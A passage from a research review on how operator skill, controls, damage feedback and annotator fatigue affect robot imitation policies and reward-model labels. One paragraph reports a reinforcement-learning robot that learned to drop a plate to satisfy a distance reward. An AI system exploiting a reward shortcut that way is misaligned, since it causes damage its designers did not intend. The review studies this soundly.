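When Mandlekar and colleagues combined the experienced and inexperienced pairs' demonstrations, success fell to 47% for policies without memory but rose to 73% for policies with it. This fits the theory that a policy without memory switches between people's styles partway through an attempt, although memory may also help for other reasons. For policies with memory, adding the adequate pair's demonstrations to the experienced pair's gave 74%, hardly more than adding the inexperienced pair's. Clumsy demonstrations therefore improved these policies, though training on 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator gave a higher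 success rate of 84%.

The researchers also tested training on deliberate failures. From each of 100 starting positions, one operator recorded an attempt that placed a can in the correct bin and another that tossed it outside. A policy that copied both kinds of attempt equally often would succeed half the time. The policy without memory succeeded 64% of the time and the one with memory 70%, but these are the best scores each policy reached during training, so they overstate typical performance.

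Newer policies handle mixed data better. The method in *Diffusion Policy* (2023) starts from random motion and refines it step by step into a plausible sequence of actions. Because it plans a sequence, it can keep to one way around an object where an older policy might switch between two. It also handles pauses better. A policy that predicts one step at a time can learn from pauses to stay still once it has stopped, and older policies often froze on real robots unless developers removed the pauses from the data. Deleting every pause is a poor solution, because tasks such as pouring sometimes require one.

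After training on the mixed operators' data, a diffusion policy averaged 82% success on the nut task, compared with 59% for an older policy with memory. These averages cover the last ten saved versions of each policy, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2021 figures. Skilled operators still mattered on a harder task, in which two robot arms passed a hammer between them. The same diffusion policy succeeded 82% of the time after learning from 200 demonstrations by one skilled operator, but only 46% after learning from 300 by the mixed group. With camera images as input, the figures were 93% and 69%.

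### Demonstrations that go wrong

The mixed robomimic operators were often inefficient, but they finished their tasks. Sojib and Begum (2024), in *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*, studied more serious errors. They give the example of a novice who slams a refrigerator door while showing a robot how to fetch milk, or who lets go of an object too early and breaks it. They collected 1,200 demonstrations in a study with 15 people who had never worked with robots. The participants controlled simulated and real arms through a phone app, partly by turning the phone itself.

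Sojib and Begum sorted the errors by how the attempt ended. Some people struggled but finished, such as one who knocked a spoon holder out of place before getting the spoon into a cup. Others failed. For comparison, the researchers added deliberate errors, such as picking up the spoon efficiently and throwing it on the table. An expert made these in simulation, and participants made some on the real robot. The researchers then replaced 20% of a set of good demonstrations with one kind of error and trained a policy with memory. The table gives the policy's success rate.

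| Task | All good | 20% struggled but finished | 20% failed | 20% deliberate errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block (simulated) | 99% | 73% | 71% | 78% |
| Move a can (simulated) | 69% | 60% | 59% | 64% |
| Place a nut (simulated) | 57% | 25% | 23% | 45% |
| Close a drawer (real) | 100% | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Put a spoon in a cup (real) | 100% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

A policy that simply copied bad attempts at their recorded rate would have lost about a fifth of its successes. The losses on the block and can were close to that. With genuine errors of either kind in its training data, the policy lost more than half its successes on the nut task and at least 80% of them on the real robot. With deliberate errors, it lost about a fifth on the nut task, none on the drawer and nearly all on the spoon. The column for people who struggled but finished is the most striking, because the policy evidently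 learned to fail from demonstrations that all ended in success.

When an automatic filter removed most of the failed attempts, the policy trained on the remaining demonstrations placed the nut 52% of the time and succeeded every time on both real tasks. Having fewer good demonstrations therefore does not explain the drop.

Beginners' genuine errors usually hurt the policy more than the expert's deliberate ones, probably partly because the expert moved efficiently and the demonstration looked much like a good one until the end, while beginners wandered in many directions. The spoon task is an exception. The real-robot results are also all multiples of 10%, which suggests there were few trials.

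These results seem to conflict with the 2021 finding that weak demonstrations can help. Sojib and Begum suggest that the robomimic operators' roundabout paths helped by showing the policy more situations. Their own participants were complete beginners, whose paths may have strayed too far to help in this way. On the nut task, the good demonstrations came from robomimic and the bad ones from the phone app, so the two sets differed in more than quality.

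It is unclear how much of this was carelessness. Sojib and Begum name unfamiliarity, fatigue and distraction as possible causes but do not separate them, and most beginners would not become good operators after three minutes with a phone app, even if they paid attention. Sojib and Begum also describe the resulting policies as unsafe, but they measured task success, so a policy that knocked over the holder before putting the spoon in the cup could still count as successful.

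The same group later studied longer tasks in *Good in Bad (GiB)* (Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues, 2026). They recruited five people aged 31 to 61 with no technical or gaming background to demonstrate simulated tasks, including loading a coffee machine and a kitchen routine with seven pick-and-place steps. Nobody told the participants to make mistakes, but the long tasks tired them, and their demonstrations often produced policies that never succeeded. The researchers also point out that discarding a whole recording because of one bad step wastes good data.

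For the real-robot test, two of the researchers acted out common user errors because they considered it unsafe to let lay users make them. This precaution was sensible, but it weakens the evidence because errors that experts act out may differ from those that lay users make. Sojib, Ghattas and Begum had themselves noted in a 2025 poster, *Curating Non-Expert Demonstrations for Safer Imitation Learning*, that lay users' errors differ from noise that researchers add to good data. The danger of letting users make errors on real robots is also one reason to study damage in simulation, where no real objects can break.

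### How much is the equipment's fault

The problem may be the controls rather than the operators. Slow, stiff or confusing controls will make even a careful person pause, overshoot and push too hard. Maniformer leans toward this explanation, and its tests provide some of the best evidence for it.

In the simulated reaching test, an extra 200 milliseconds of delay doubled the time operators needed, and 800 milliseconds raised it nearly fivefold, to about 62 seconds. Reducing the total delay below roughly 100 milliseconds made little further difference. Faster computing may not shorten the delay, because some motion filters ran in less than a hundredth of a millisecond and still made certain movements lag by more than 200 milliseconds.

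Stiff controls matter more for safety because they increase force. When the experienced operator opened a door, peak force was about three and a half times as high under stiff control as under compliant control, which yields on contact. Someone who saw only the stiff-control recording would probably blame the operator for being rough. The gap was similar for wiping a whiteboard, at 94.4 newtons against 29.2, but stacking blocks, which involves little pushing, produced nearly equal peaks. These force figures come from representative runs, not averages, but compliant control also had higher success rates across 30 trials per setting. On the door, the whiteboard and a box that the robot carried with both arms, operators succeeded every time with compliant control and 80–87% of the time with stiff control.

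Equipment also seems to affect how long people can work comfortably. Operators averaged 19 minutes in a headset, compared with 62 at a flat screen. The team left out two headset sessions, which ended after 3 and 8 minutes. Including them would lower the headset average to about 16 minutes and widen the gap. The team did not measure whether uncomfortable operators recorded worse demonstrations.

Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, tested how the equipment used to record demonstrations affects the trained policy. One person practiced equally with three methods, then recorded 100 episodes per task with each: guiding the arm by hand, moving a virtual-reality controller, and using a spacemouse, a small 3D steering device. Guiding by hand gave the most successful policies for opening a drawer and turning a glass upside down. It did poorly for pressing a sanitizer pump because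 the system recorded the arm's position but not its force, and the correction that made the replay work also made the motion jerky. Each policy had only 20 test trials, but the same person produced better or worse training data depending on the method.

Guiding the robot by hand gave the best policies on two of the three tasks, and most of the 12 students in the accompanying user study preferred this way of controlling it. For large-scale data collection, though, most preferred teleoperation, because guiding by hand is tiring and requires replaying every episode afterward.

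What operators see on screen can also affect how well they demonstrate a task. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) asked 18 novices to use a robot hand to put a simulated mug in a box. Six saw the hand's real shape and completed 320 of 600 attempts. Another six saw only dots at the fingertips and joints, with the thumb and index finger highlighted, and completed 441. The dots hid less of the scene and brightened near the mug, so either feature could have helped. With six people per group, some of the difference may also be due to who was in each group.

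Easier control did not always produce better training data. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained policies on 100 successful demonstrations from each group. When the policy received the scene as a 3D point cloud, the highlighted-finger group's demonstrations gave the lowest success rate of the three novice groups, 46%. When the policy received the same dots the operators saw, plus two on the mug, those demonstrations gave the highest, 57%. Demonstrations seem to be more useful when the policy's input includes the cues that guided the person.

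Two smaller tests also suggest that equipment affects policies. Van Haastregt and colleagues let operators trigger an automatic motion for the awkward part of a task, and the resulting demonstrations produced better policies. In *The Role of Embodiment in Intuitive Whole-Body Teleoperation for Mobile Manipulation* (2025), a policy failed after learning from demonstrations recorded with a control scheme that did not coordinate the robot's base with its arm. The researchers caution that this test was too small to be statistically representative.

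Given these experiments, equipment is the first thing to suspect when recordings are full of pauses, detours and corrections. The experiments also show that the controls can cause a competent person to apply far too much force. They do not show that operators' choices are unimportant, because most of the experiments compare machines rather than levels of care.

People using the same equipment still differ. With the ordinary picture of the robot hand, experts in Yamaguchi and colleagues' study succeeded in 90% of attempts and novices in 53%, a difference due mostly to skill. Style can also vary. In the DexDICE experiment, one person recorded both aggressive and cautious driving with the same joystick, so neither skill nor equipment explains the contrast.

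Bad equipment can also lead to carelessness. If a headset becomes uncomfortable after 19 minutes and the shift lasts hours, the operator may start taking shortcuts. Better equipment or shorter sessions might then prevent more carelessness than telling operators to concentrate.

In practice, having a skilled, careful person repeat the task on the same equipment can help separate the causes. If the fault persists, as the high force did when an experienced operator opened the stiff door, the equipment alone can explain it. None of these experiments tested for haste, which would require keeping the person and equipment the same, adding time pressure, and measuring the damage the trained policy causes.

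## Trials that warn robot operators about damage and errors

Robots can learn to do less damage when the people demonstrating a task can see how much damage they are causing. The main evidence comes from OopsieVerse, a simulator that Balaji and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin released in June 2026. It continuously estimates the damage to each object and to the robot. Operators can watch this estimate as they work, and developers can use it afterward to remove damaging examples or correct a policy already trained on them.

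The results are good evidence that unsafe demonstrations produce unsafe policies, but much weaker evidence that the demonstrators were careless, because someone watching a robot through a camera may be unable to tell how hard it is pressing.

### How the simulator measures damage

Each tracked object starts with 100 points of health, and an object with several parts is only as healthy as its worst part. At every step of the simulation, the software subtracts points for force, heat and liquid.

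To score force, the software compares the direction of each contact force with the direction in which the object is accelerating. The force along that direction, $F_\parallel$, is large in a knock or a fall. The force at right angles to it, $F_\perp$, is large when something squeezes or presses on the object. The software then computes

$$\text{load}=\alpha F_\parallel+\beta F_\perp,\qquad \text{damage}=\Lambda\,\max(\text{load}-E,\;0)$$

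The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how sensitive the object is to each kind of force. $E$ is the load the object can take without damage, and $\Lambda$ is the number of points it loses for each unit of load above $E$.

For the wineglass, $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.5$, $E=15$ and $\Lambda=100$. Suppose a box hits the glass with 12 newtons along the direction of acceleration and 4 newtons across it. The load is $12+2=14$, so the glass is unharmed. If the 12 newtons become 14, the load rises to 16 and the glass loses all 100 points of health at once. The robot loses health more gradually. It can take a load of 70 without damage. If it presses steadily on a counter with 80 newtons, it loses 2 points per step, so its health falls to 94 after three steps.

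The penalties for heat and liquid work similarly. The robot loses one point per step for each degree above 40. A laptop can touch 20 simulated particles of liquid without harm, but it loses 5 points per step for each additional particle.

Balaji and colleagues set these values by hand and acknowledge that they only approximate how real objects break. Rough values are enough to distinguish a gentle placement from a shove, but they also determine which objects the robot learns to treat as fragile.

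### Health bars and filtered demonstrations

Operators recorded half of the demonstrations with an ordinary camera view. For the other half, they also saw a live health bar for each tracked object, even when the object was off camera. The software could also tint damaged objects red.

The paper's appendix lists 360 episodes, split equally between the two conditions. There were 90 each for shelving a box and picking up an egg, and 60 each for adding wood to a lit fireplace, pouring water near a laptop, and wiping a countertop. (The main text gives totals of 90 in one place and 450 in another.)

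The researchers trained policies on five versions of the data:

- all the episodes
- only the episodes recorded with health bars
- only the episodes recorded without health bars
- all the episodes except those in which any object's health fell below 95
- all the episodes, minus individual moments that led to a loss of more than five points within the next eight steps

The sets recorded with and without health bars are equal in size, so the amount of data can't explain a difference between them. Removing individual moments keeps more data than removing whole episodes, but it can miss accidents that develop slowly. If the robot leaves a box leaning on a glass and the glass topples several seconds later, the moments that caused the fall stay in the training set.

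Each policy attempted its task 30 times, with the objects varying in position and size. An attempt counted as safe if it reached the goal and every object's health stayed above 95.

The policy that learned from all the episodes wiped the countertop every time, but only 35% of its attempts were safe. In the other tasks too, policies trained on all the data, or on only the episodes without health bars, often reached the goal by doing damage. Policies trained on the episodes with health bars, or on either filtered set, were substantially safer and finished almost as often. Adding the episodes without health bars doubled the data but made the policies less safe.

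On the shelf task, filtering changed where the robot put the box. The policy trained on filtered episodes tended to move toward the side of the shelf with a paper bag of flour, away from the glass and bottles, even though it then had to push against the bag. This is sensible because a bag of flour is sturdier than a wineglass, but it also reflects the simulator's settings, under which the flour can take 1,500 newtons before it loses any health. A robot that learned from these settings might be too rough with a bag of something softer.

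Balaji and colleagues also tested two kinds of policy on a real robot arm, which shelved a box and poured water. Each kind made 20 attempts in total.

| Training data | Finished | Finished safely | Behaved unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes without health bars | 70% | 5% | 75% |
| Filtered episodes | 75% | 65% | 15% |

Unsafe behavior, such as toppling a bottle or spilling water on the laptop, fell by 60 percentage points, from 15 attempts to 3. The difference is too large to put down to luck, even with so few attempts. However, the filtered set contained episodes from both conditions, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the live health bars from the effect of removing damaging episodes. The researchers also judged safety by sight, so they would miss a hand pressing too hard on a shelf.

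### Correcting an unsafe policy

Another experiment trained a policy to copy 25 safe demonstrations and 25 unsafe ones. The task was to move a cup of water without spilling it on electronics. The policy moved the cup successfully every time, but safely only 20% of the time.

That is worse than the demonstrations, half of which were safe. Switching between safe and unsafe styles partway through an attempt could produce this result, since a policy that chose between them twice, independently and with even odds, would complete only 25% of attempts safely. The policy may also have averaged the two styles, because it could represent only one motion at a time, with some random variation around it. The paper reports no policy trained on the 25 safe demonstrations alone, so some of the spills may have been unrelated to the unsafe demonstrations.

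The researchers then corrected the policy with reinforcement learning, using a reward that subtracts damage:

$$r=r_{\text{task}}-w\,(d_{\text{force}}+d_{\text{heat}}+d_{\text{liquid}})$$

Here $r_{\text{task}}$ rewards progress toward the goal and $w$ sets how much damage matters. After 30,000 training steps in the simulator, the policy moved the cup safely every time.

A lighter correction helped less on the shelf task. The policy trained without health bars had shelved the box safely in 13% of attempts, and the correction raised this to 33%. The correction left the policy unchanged and only steered the random starting point from which the policy generates each motion, so it could favor safer motions the policy already produced but could not easily add new ones. If hurried operators rarely show the safe way around a glass, this kind of correction may have few safe motions to favor.

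In a third test, a robot had to learn to put a plate on a counter by trial and error, without demonstrations. It was rewarded for bringing the plate closer to its target. It learned to drop the plate, which was the quickest way to close the distance, and almost none of its attempts were safe. Adding a penalty for damage raised the share of safe attempts to more than 80%. A robot can therefore learn an unsafe shortcut on its own if its goal leaves out damage, so such a shortcut doesn't prove that a demonstrator was careless.

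The same caution applies to ready-made robot models, which may do damage because they are clumsy at unfamiliar tasks. Balaji and colleagues tested GR00T on eight tasks, and it finished an average of 60% of attempts but only 11% without any damage. Another general-purpose model, π0, did worse on the four of these tasks where it did anything meaningful. It finished 17.5% of attempts, none of them safely. Balaji and colleagues report 30 attempts per task, but GR00T's percentages for individual tasks are all multiples of 4, which fits 25 attempts better.

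One of GR00T's results also shows that comparing the completion rate with the safe completion rate can miss damage in failed attempts. When moving an item from the counter to the microwave, GR00T finished 20% of attempts, all of them without damage, so the two rates were identical. But the average health across all attempts was only 29 out of 100, because the failed attempts caused damage.

### Missing information or missing care

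The experiment doesn't establish that the operators without health bars were careless or that the bars made them more careful. Balaji and colleagues do not report how many operators took part, whether the same people worked in both conditions, or what instructions they received about damage. If the same people recorded the episodes without health bars first, practice could explain some of the improvement.

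The countertop task had the most striking result, but it is also the task where carelessness is hardest to infer. It tracked damage to the robot from pressing too hard. A camera image of a sponge on a counter looks much the same at 60 newtons as at 90, so even a very careful operator could have exceeded the limit without noticing. A careful operator could also have missed the danger in the fireplace task, which was heat.

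Care could matter more in the tasks with visible hazards, because operators could see the wineglass and the laptop at least some of the time and choose to stay clear of them. They also knew that nothing real would break, which may have made them less cautious than they would be in a kitchen. The health bars could have made them more careful by reminding them to pay attention or by giving them a score to protect.

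The bars also can't have worked the same way for every object. The robot's health drops a little at a time, so an operator who sees the bar fall can ease off, but the wineglass can go from full health to zero in a single step, too fast for the operator to react. For fragile objects, the bar mainly shows the operator afterward that the attempt did damage. Operators may have learned from one attempt to the next, or discarded bad attempts and recorded new ones, and the paper does not mention which.

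Asking operators after each attempt whether they thought they had damaged anything would help to separate accepted risks from missing information.

*HapticWorld* (Peng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that information matters, because the researchers varied only what the operator could feel. They built a simulator that predicts both the next camera image and the forces on the robot's joints. A motorized controller pushes back against the operator's hand with those forces. For comparison, the researchers turned off the push but left everything else the same, including the force readings stored for training.

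When operators could not feel the push, they completed fewer demonstrations in ten minutes: 21 instead of 26 for opening a microwave, 8 instead of 19 for wiping a whiteboard, and 14 instead of 22 for flipping a box upright. Policies trained on 50 of these demonstrations also did worse on a real robot than policies whose demonstrators had felt the forces. They succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts instead of 19 with the microwave, 5 instead of 19 with the whiteboard, and 6 instead of 16 with the box.

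Every demonstration in both sets had reached its goal, so a check on task success would not have shown the difference. Operators who couldn't feel the forces pressed either too lightly or too hard, and wiping suffered most because it allows the least error in either direction. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem, since a real whiteboard stops the arm and the simulated one did not. Still, the operators had no less reason to be careful when they couldn't feel the forces, so lack of information alone was enough to spoil their data.

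A visual display of force can help too. In *Towards Human-Like Manipulation through RL-Augmented Teleoperation and Mixture-of-Dexterous-Experts VLA* (2026), an operator assembling gears succeeded in 93 of 100 attempts with force and touch information shown in the headset, and in 85 of 100 without it. The session took 65 minutes with the display and 75 without. Without it, operators often gripped too hard or let objects slip. The eight extra successes could be partly due to chance or practice. Equipment delays can also keep information from reaching operators in time.

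### Advice after each attempt

Narayanan and colleagues, at the engineering company Siemens, tested feedback that comes after an attempt instead of during it. Their system, published in May 2026, scores each attempt from 0 to 10 based on four measures of motion: smoothness, stalling, opening and closing of the gripper, and commands near the limits of their range. An AI model that interprets images also checks the camera view every 2.5 seconds, estimates how far the task has progressed and flags anything unexpected. A language model then uses the results to write advice for the next attempt. When an operator had trouble passing an object between the robot's hands, for example, the system suggested gripping the object at its very end to leave room for the other hand.

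The researchers first tested the system on 100 recorded episodes in which a humanoid robot put an object into a box. Experts had judged 28 of them to be failures. The system caught 24 of these and wrongly flagged 2 successes as failures. It tended to miss failures when something blocked the camera or the mistake was too slight to see clearly.

The system took 43 seconds to analyze a typical 50-second episode. Starting the analysis while the operator was still working cut the wait after the episode to about 20 seconds. An expert needed only 15 seconds to review an episode, so the system's advantage is that it doesn't need an expert on hand.

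Three novices then used the robot, making 30 attempts at each task they tried. On the task of passing an object between hands, only one of the novices received feedback.

| Operator | Average major errors | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 1.4 | 87% | 51 s |
| Without feedback, first operator | 2.0 | 67% | 45 s |
| Without feedback, second operator | 2.9 | 53% | 72 s |

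These results are encouraging but weak. Only one person received feedback, so that person's natural ability could explain the whole difference. The system that gave the advice also counted the errors, and an attempt with three or fewer counted as a success. The study therefore shows that a person coached by the system did well by the system's own standards. Narayanan and colleagues did not train a policy on the demonstrations, so it is unknown whether those with better scores would have produced a better robot.

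Over many attempts, the feedback could also teach operators to raise their scores by giving up useful caution. Suppose an operator pauses for five seconds in a 50-second episode to check what is behind a wineglass. The pause adds 10 percentage points to the share of time the robot barely moves, which the system counts as stalling, and this can lower the score. An operator who moves smoothly past the glass avoids this penalty. Discouraging such pauses could also undermine methods such as Oh's, which treat slow movement as a sign that the demonstrator sees a danger.

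Two features of the Siemens system might limit this problem. It sets its thresholds from expert demonstrations of the same task, so a pause that experts also make may not count against a novice. Its image model is meant to detect unexpected scenes, so it might detect a toppled glass. The study didn't test either possibility.

Health bars carry a similar risk, but a smaller one because they measure damage more directly. Operators may protect objects that have a bar and be less careful with everything else. For example, if nobody has set up damage tracking for a vase, an operator can break it without any health bar dropping.

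### Warnings about motions a robot cannot perform

In some recording methods, the demonstrator performs the task with a handheld gripper instead of a robot. This is quick and natural, but a person can move faster or farther than the robot can. Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, built a system that warns people when they do this. It predicts the command that would produce each movement, then predicts where that command would take the robot. A large gap between the demonstrated and predicted positions means the robot could not follow the movement.

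The system can warn people by vibrating the handle during the movement or by showing a color-coded path afterward. The researchers had 15 people demonstrate two tasks, first without warnings and then with vibration, the colored path or both. They trained a policy on each person's demonstrations and ran each policy on a real robot.

| Warning | Inserting a peg: policy success | Tracing a circle: policy success |
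|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 27% |
| Vibration | 66% | 80% |
| Colored path | 78% | 60% |
| Both | 90% | 88% |

The gains are large, but part of them may come from practice because everyone worked without warnings first. The policies trained on the later demonstrations also benefited from a training method that ignored motions the robot couldn't perform, but this probably explains little of the improvement. When Takahashi and colleagues trained policies without that step on demonstrations from people who had received both warnings, the policies still succeeded 88% of the time on each task.

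The peg result partly reflects safety, since an attempt counted as a success only if the robot stayed within its workspace and didn't touch an obstacle. But the researchers didn't count collisions separately, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from fewer collisions.

The original demonstrations weren't careless either. Novices can't be expected to know a robot's speed limit, and sometimes the instructions encourage haste. In an earlier four-person study, *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observations through a Hand-mounted Demonstration Interface* (2025), Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara told demonstrators the robot's limits and asked them to finish as quickly as possible within them. Anyone who occasionally went over the limit was doing roughly what the researchers had asked.

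Warnings can also be tiring. In the 2026 study, people who received only vibration reported significantly more effort and frustration when tracing circles, probably because they had to monitor their speed constantly. Over a full shift, warnings that improve each demonstration might also add to the fatigue that causes errors, but the study was too short to test this.

*ARMimic* (2025) describes a related system that uses augmented reality to warn people about collisions and positions the robot can't reach. When the researchers added 50 human-hand demonstrations to a training set, with no further robot data, the policy succeeded more often. But it also approached a block from a lower angle, as people do, and the robot occasionally touched the floor of the workspace. The hand movements were harmless when people made them, so this is another way an unsafe policy can arise without carelessness.

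Another approach is to explain to demonstrators how the robot learns. Someone who knows that it will copy an accidental shove might take more care to avoid one, or record the attempt again. In *Understanding and Quantifying Human Factors in Programming from Demonstration*, Mehak, Jain and colleagues (2023) proposed a study in which one group would receive such an explanation and another only general instructions. They planned to compare the groups' demonstrations, the robot's performance and the demonstrators' workload, but the paper has no results.

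### Software that blocks or corrects commands

Software can block an unsafe command instead of warning the operator about it. *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control* (2019) tested this with 20 people steering a simulated lunar lander past obstacles. The software rejected commands that would make the lander unstable and took over when the lander came too close to an obstacle, but it did not help people reach the goal. People completed 96.0% of their demonstrations safely with the software and 38.5% without it.

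Much of this difference was due to skill. One of the courses had a narrow passage, and none of the ten people who began without help got through it safely on their own. Those who began with help later managed it unaided in 18% of attempts, so the software may also have helped people learn. But the software made them slower. On the course without obstacles, successful attempts averaged 27 seconds with help and 15.5 seconds without.

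The researchers then trained a policy on these demonstrations. Although every demonstration was safe, the policy failed to avoid the obstacles in the narrow passage unless the same safety software was running. Small errors probably took the robot into positions that no demonstration had covered. The evidence consists of plotted paths, without a collision rate, but it suggests that blocking unsafe commands during recording doesn't remove the need for safeguards when the robot is in use.

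Combining human and automatic control can also create new dangers, because the average of two safe commands, like the average of two safe demonstrations, can run straight into an obstacle. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, address this by checking the command after combining the two. They define the spare distance $h$ as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a safety margin, and they limit how much of it the robot can use up in one step:

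$$h_{\text{now}}-h_{\text{next}}\;\le\;\gamma h_{\text{now}}+\beta h_{\text{now}}^3$$

If $\gamma=0.1$ and we ignore the cubed term, a robot with 10 centimeters to spare can move at most 1 centimeter closer in the next step, and a robot with 1 centimeter to spare can move at most 1 millimeter closer. The robot slows as it approaches the margin and, in the ideal case, never crosses it, but the software enforces the limit only approximately. In a virtual-reality study with ten people, the software reduced the time the robot spent too close to obstacles without making the task harder to complete.

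Distance is the wrong measure for some accidents. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a filter that learned to recognize when a robot is about to spill an open bag of candy. The filter overrode the operator's command to grip the bag by its base and pull up sharply, but only slowed the motion when the operator moved the bag from side to side. The demonstration covered live control, and no policy was trained on the corrected movements.

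Software can also help the operator finish a delicate movement. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026), operators fitted gears together, sometimes with this help and sometimes without it. When the researchers recorded an equal number of attempts each way, the policy trained on assisted demonstrations inserted the gear in 11 of 20 tests, and the policy trained on unassisted ones in 1 of 20. The gap remained, at 9 to 0, when they used equal numbers of successful demonstrations, so the help did more than increase the number of successful examples. Even the successful unassisted attempts often contained large corrections, abrupt recoveries and accidental contact.

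Few of these trials measured whether the resulting policy was safe.

| What the operator received | Trial | Trained a policy? | Evidence about the policy's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live health bars | Balaji and colleagues | Yes | Damage measured in simulation |
| Felt forces | Peng and colleagues | Yes | None; measured success only |
| Advice after each attempt | Narayanan and colleagues | No | None |
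| Warnings about impossible motions | Takahashi and colleagues | Yes | Partial; success on one task required avoiding an obstacle |
| Blocked commands, lunar lander | *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control* | Yes | Plotted paths; unsafe unless the software kept running |
| Blocked commands, robot arm | Guler and colleagues | No | None |
| Help with delicate movements | *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* | Yes | None; measured success only |

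## Experiments on tired, hurried and inattentive annotators

No published experiment seems to test every step from a tired annotator to an unsafe language model. The annotator's condition would have to change the labels, the changed labels would have to change the reward model, and the language model trained on the reward model's scores would have to behave less safely. Researchers have tested parts of this chain, but rarely more than two steps at once.

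The best evidence is on how bad labels affect reward models, because researchers can reverse labels on purpose and measure the damage. There is much less evidence on how fatigue changes labels, and very little on whether the final model becomes less safe, as opposed to less helpful.

### Time on task

Measurements of annotator fatigue are scarce. In *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024), people testing a labeling tool began to show signs of fatigue after an hour. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes a system that assigns work according to annotators' mood and fatigue. Its developers found no figures on how much fatigue worsens performance in specific tasks, so they had to assume a value.

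The most detailed record comes from *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, the study that found lengthening runs of identical labels. Three students, all native speakers of the southern African language Setswana, judged the sentiment of tweets in seven batches of about 500. The researchers measured agreement with a form of kappa, which discounts the matches that guessing would produce:

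$$\kappa=\frac{P-1/k}{1-1/k}$$

Here $P$ is the share of label pairs that match and $k$ is the number of possible labels, which is five. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, which means $P$ fell from about 94% to 68%.

Haste doesn't seem to explain much of the fall in agreement. The median time between labels shrank from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but the largest speed-up came between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady. Agreement fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth, from 0.82 to 0.64, after the pace had leveled off. Difficulty doesn't explain much either, at least as far as the researchers could measure it. Annotators agreed nearly as often on long tweets as on short ones, and nearly as often on tweets that software struggled to identify as Setswana as on those it identified easily.

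The best predictor of agreement was how far apart in time the three students labeled the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labeled it within a minute and 0.65 when the first and last labels were more than a day apart. The gaps were longer in later batches, and the researchers suggest that tests and deadlines were the reason. The fifth batch coincided with the end of an academic quarter, and in the seventh the average gap was over 20 days.

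This could mean that the students' standards drifted apart as they squeezed the work in around their studies. But the three of them reached the same tweet within a minute of each other 901 times, so they may well have been working side by side. They were supposed to label independently. If they talked, this inflated their early agreement, and part of the later decline came from losing that inflation. Fatigue, deadlines and scheduling also changed together, so one campaign with three annotators can't separate their effects.

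Emotional strain is even less well understood, since Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer no measurements for their rater-state hypothesis.

### Screen design and suggested answers

Task design is easier to study than fatigue, because researchers can assign people to different versions of a task. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, describe an experiment with five versions of a labeling screen. Depending on the version, annotators marked 52–59% of items as offensive and 27–34% as hate speech. Classifiers trained on the different sets of labels also differed, with balanced accuracy of 77–80% for offensive language and 68–70% for hate speech. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on the two classes, so a classifier can't score well by always guessing the common one.)

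This experiment is one of the few that connect the conditions of annotation to a trained model. But the condition was the layout of a screen, which can affect even a careful annotator, as can the order of items. Eckman and colleagues cite earlier work showing that order affects labels, and they describe how a judgment can shift toward or away from the previous item. They recommend giving each annotator a different order, which would keep these effects from all pointing the same way.

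Many annotators now check labels suggested by an AI system, so they can take a new shortcut by simply accepting the suggestion. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 people. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and decided whether the value was correct. The researchers had planted the errors. A randomly chosen half of the participants also had to type in the right value whenever they rejected one.

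The extra step made people reject fewer values and accept more wrong ones, as one would expect if some were avoiding work. Their overall accuracy didn't fall, because they also rejected fewer correct values. It was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, and this difference disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for their other characteristics. The same change in behavior could still be bad for safety labels, since approving a dangerous answer usually does more harm than rejecting a harmless one.

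Other results suggest that lack of effort was not the main problem. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference, although it may have been too small or too hard to win. People spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not. They caught 82% of errors such as a wrong digit and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the task's rules to spot. People with favorable attitudes toward AI missed more errors than skeptics did.

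Beck and colleagues did not limit anyone's time, but they cite earlier work in which people relied more on an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide. They also cite evidence that people make more systematic errors, which don't cancel out, when they see suggested labels.

### Answers with no stable preference behind them

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer opinion questions even when they have no opinion. One way to detect this is to ask again later. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to two public datasets: PRISM, in which people rated chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which they rated how harmful a request was. They looked for cases in which the same annotator scored two nearly identical items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

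By this test, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The PRISM figure depends on which pairs are counted, and it is 55% in an appendix that uses a much larger pool. In PluriHarms, one annotator gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, then gave a 0 to a reworded version.

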